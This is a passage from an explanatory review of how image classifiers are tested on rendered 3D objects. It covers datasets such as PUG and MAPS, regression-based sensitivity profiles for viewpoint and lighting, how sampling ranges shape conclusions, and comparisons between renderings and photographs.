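Titanium is the material closest to grey paint. It halved ResNet-50's accuracy, so losing the original surface does a lot of harm even without a misleading pattern. Camouflage did more harm, although the comparison rests on only 15 correct pictures for titanium and five for camouflage. DINOv2-L did worse with titanium than with camouflage. The materials also differ in how strange they make each object look, since camouflage is more unusual on a microphone than on a fighter jet.

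*What's in Common?* (2025) has a similar problem. It tested models that answer questions about pictures, and they generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones of the same complexity. But the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and objects at odd relative sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. The paper mentions both this unusual content and a general mismatch with the training data as possible causes, and the comparison can't separate them.

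### More objects with a game engine

In *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to address the shortage of objects and realism. Their ImageNet test set has 724 3D models from 151 classes, almost five per class. They varied the background, size, texture, light, and the orientation of the object and the camera, but only one at a time.

This design gives 122 pictures per model and 88,328 in total, whereas rendering every combination would take more than nine million pictures per model. However, it can't detect interactions, such as ResNet-18 failing to recognise an orange at a particular zoom level in only one of 3DB's panoramas.

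The table shows average accuracy over all the settings of a factor:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

These figures are absolute accuracies, not drops from a standard picture. The low accuracy in the last column may therefore mean that lighting matters a great deal, or that the pictures in that series were already difficult for some other reason. The 3D models may also cause errors, since Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that their quality varies significantly in this set.

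Accuracy on ImageNet had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the paper's renderings. But the paper lists only 11 models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

### A recognisable view of every mesh

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,618 meshes in 560 ImageNet classes. Users can render new pictures in Blender, a free 3D program, and set nine factors to any value within a range. Four concern the camera (its direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll), three the light (direction, elevation and power) and two the background (hue and saturation).

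If a classifier fails on a mesh, the mesh itself may be bad. To check this, Galella and colleagues searched for at least one view of each mesh that a classifier recognised. They used CMA-ES, a search method that works by guided trial and error:

1. Draw six random combinations of the nine factors around a starting point.
2. Render them and rank the pictures by the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
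3. Move the centre and spread of the random draws towards the best combinations, and draw six more.
4. Stop when the classifier gets a picture right, or after 100 rounds. After a failure, start again from another point, up to ten times in all.

ResNet-50 recognised 2,604 of the meshes in at least one view, the transformer ViT-B/16 recognised 2,605, and AlexNet 2,581. All three failed on five meshes. These were mostly long objects, such as a bullet train, which looked tiny because Galella and colleagues had scaled every mesh to the same maximum size. When they allowed closer camera positions, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

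This is a useful check on the meshes, but an easy one to pass. The search can try up to 6,000 pictures of a mesh and needs to succeed on only one, which could be a lucky view. For ViT-B/16 it succeeded much sooner, after a median of seven rounds, so most meshes are probably sound. The scarf is a reason for caution, though, because none of the 20 models in the main experiment recognised it in any of the randomly sampled pictures.

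### From 5,000 pictures to a sensitivity profile

For the main experiment, Galella and colleagues chose 100 classes and rendered 5,000 pictures of each mesh. They picked the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations. This covers the ranges evenly without rendering every combination of settings.

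They summarised the classifier's response to each picture by its margin:

margin = z_c − (highest logit among the other classes)

Here z_c is the logit of the correct class c. If the correct class, "mug", has a logit of 7 and the runner-up, "bucket", has 5, the margin is 2. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive. Unlike the logit alone, the margin doesn't change when every logit rises or falls by the same amount.

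For each model and mesh, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the factors:

predicted margin = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

They first rescaled the margin and every factor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the coefficient β for distance is −0.5, moving the camera away by one standard deviation lowers the margin by half of its own standard deviation. They represented full-circle angles by their sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours.

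The fit is R², the share of the variation in the margin that the regression predicts on pictures not used to fit it:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Because the sampled factors are nearly uncorrelated, a coefficient of −0.5 for distance accounts for about 0.5², or 25%, of the variation. If the total R² were only 0.3, the coefficients would rank the factors correctly within the explained 30% of the behaviour, but the other 70% would remain unexplained.

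A straight line also misses some strong effects. If the margin is high when the camera is level with the object and low when the camera is above or below it, the best-fitting straight line is flat. Galella and colleagues therefore fitted a second regression with squares and products of the factors.

Distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regression, and greater distance went with a lower margin. Elevation had a strong curved effect in the second regression, with the margin falling sharply at very high and very low viewpoints. Both factors mattered more than light, and both were among the top three for all 20 models, whatever their accuracy on ImageNet.

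Galella and colleagues attribute this to distances and elevations that are presumably rare in ImageNet. That may be part of the explanation, but distance also removes detail. An object at the far end of their range appears about an eighth as wide as at the near end, in a picture only 224 pixels across. Even a classifier trained on distant objects would have less detail to work with. Testing people on the same pictures would help separate the effect of unfamiliar views from that of lost detail.

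The rescaling also means that two classifiers could have identical coefficients even if one's margin varied between 9 and 11 and the other's between −10 and 10. The coefficients therefore show which factors matter most to a model relative to the others, but not whether any of them matters enough to cause an error.

The profiles do show differences that can't be seen from accuracy alone. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar average accuracy on the renderings, but they respond differently to background saturation and light power. Newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt had profiles closer to those of transformers than to those of older convolutional networks. Galella and colleagues attribute this to the newer networks' design, but training could also be responsible, since a modern training recipe considerably changed ResNet-50's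 results in the shape and texture tests.

### What the ranges decide

A factor can dominate a regression because the classifier is sensitive to it or because the experimenter varied it more. Suppose a classifier's margin follows this invented rule exactly:

margin = 5 − distance + 4 × light power

Light power varies from 0.1 to 1, as in *MAPS*. Values spread evenly over a range have a standard deviation equal to the width of the range divided by √12. Light power therefore contributes 4 × 0.9 / √12 = 1.04 to the variation in the margin. If distance runs from 1 to 8, again as in *MAPS*, it contributes 7 / √12 = 2.02. The standard deviation of the margin is √(1.04² + 2.02²) = 2.27, and dividing each contribution by it gives the coefficients:

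| Range of distance | Coefficient for distance | Coefficient for light power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | −0.89 | 0.46 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.49 | 0.87 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but the more important factor changes from distance to light.

This may be why the two datasets seem to disagree about lighting, which was associated with the lowest accuracies in *PUG* but had a small effect in *MAPS*. The datasets use different light settings, measures and objects, so neither result shows how much lighting matters in general.

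How researchers sample within a range has a similar effect. Galella and colleagues sampled elevation evenly over 180°, from straight above to straight below, so a third of their pictures come from within 30° of one of those extremes. Camera positions spread evenly over a sphere would put only 13% there. Their sampling gives the most difficult views extra weight, and probably makes elevation look more important than it would with cameras spread evenly over the sphere.

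The choice of range can also change which classifier scores best. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that model rankings changed with the strength of an edit, even for a simple contrast change at seven levels, and that a single overall average hid this. A benchmark for a particular use could take its ranges from photographs of that use. For a camera on a supermarket shelf, it would include a narrow range of distances and hardly any views from below.

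Galella and colleagues don't claim to measure robustness in actual use. Their scenes have plain-coloured backgrounds, so the results can't show how a classifier responds to a kitchen or a forest. The objects also have no ground beneath them, nothing blocks the view of them, and each always keeps its own surface.

### Rendering time and the supply of meshes

Unreal Engine took about one second to render a 512-by-512-pixel image on a V100 graphics processor. 3DB took about 15 seconds for complex scenes, but it ran on CPUs and used a different renderer, so the comparison isn't exact. With 64 V100s, Bordes and colleagues rendered more than 200,000 images in about an hour.

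These times still limit large experiments. At 5,000 pictures per mesh, all 2,618 meshes in *MAPS* would need about 13 million pictures. One graphics processor would take five months at one picture per second, or more than six years at 15 seconds per picture. Limiting the experiment to 100 classes kept it manageable.

Good 3D models are harder to get than computing time. Galella and colleagues searched Sketchfab, a website where people share 3D models, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and recorded up to eight realistic candidates for each. They excluded models that had restrictive licences, were made by AI, or came from creators who had opted out of use in AI. They also removed display stands by hand and turned objects that faced the wrong way. In the end, 440 classes had no usable 3D model.

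*MAPS* covers at least 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals, including five of the 118 dog breeds. This gap matters because much of the work on photographs concerns animals. *ImageNet-E* consists mostly of animal photographs, and Waterbirds is about birds. A result about pianos seen from above may not apply to terriers, which bend and have fur that is hard to model.

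Licences affect who can repeat the work. Galella and colleagues kept only models that anyone can redistribute, including for commercial use. The *PUG* datasets are for non-commercial use, and their licence forbids training generative models on them.

### Checks against photographs

Leinberger's August 2026 thesis makes the largest comparison of renderings with photographs among these studies, but it compares whole datasets rather than matching scenes. He tested 28 versions of image models on his own renderings and on existing collections of photographs. DINOv2-L's accuracy fell from 81.1% on ImageNet to 38.6% on the renderings with varied materials, backgrounds and viewpoints, and a ResNet-50's fell from 74.0% to 7.7%.

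The ranking of the models held up much better. Leinberger measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists and is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.83 between the renderings and ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in unusual positions. It was 0.94 for a second set of renderings, in which he gave the objects plain plastic surfaces. The correlations with ImageNet's photographs were lower, at 0.60 and 0.69.

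DINOv3-B, a medium-sized successor to DINOv2, scored 26.8% on the first set but only 8.2% on the plastic objects. The drop seems to reflect a real weakness, not just an artifact of the plastic, because the model also scored only 10.9% on ObjectNet, where the DINOv2 model of similar size scored 27.2%. Overall, models that did better on the renderings tended to cope better with difficult photographs, but their scores were a poor guide to their accuracy on those photographs. Several of the 28 versions share the same underlying network, so there were fewer than 28 independent comparisons.

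Agreement between rankings doesn't show that the same factors cause the errors. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, provide some evidence on that for one factor, the viewpoint. They used renderings of 8,200 household products and photographs from videos in which people walked around an object. For each view, they measured how much a model's internal representation changed between that view and its neighbours, and they labelled the 3% with the largest changes unstable. They then divided the unstable views into two groups. "Accidental" views hide an object's shape, as when a painting faces exactly sideways, and the others are merely unusual. CLIP's accuracy was as follows:

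| View | Renderings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.23% | 78.58% |
| Unusual | 22.47% | 68.45% |
| Accidental | 0.84% | 48.36% |

The order is the same in both columns, which supports using renderings to find difficult viewpoints, but the effect is much larger in the renderings. On unusual views, CLIP lost 44% of its accuracy in the renderings and 13% in the photographs. On accidental views, it lost 98% and 38%.

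The two collections contain different objects and categories, so realism may account for little of this difference. The photographs also show real surroundings, so a classifier that can't recognise an object by its shape may still classify it correctly from the room, which it can't do when the background is blank. Experiments with isolated 3D objects may therefore exaggerate how often an awkward viewpoint causes an error in an ordinary photograph.
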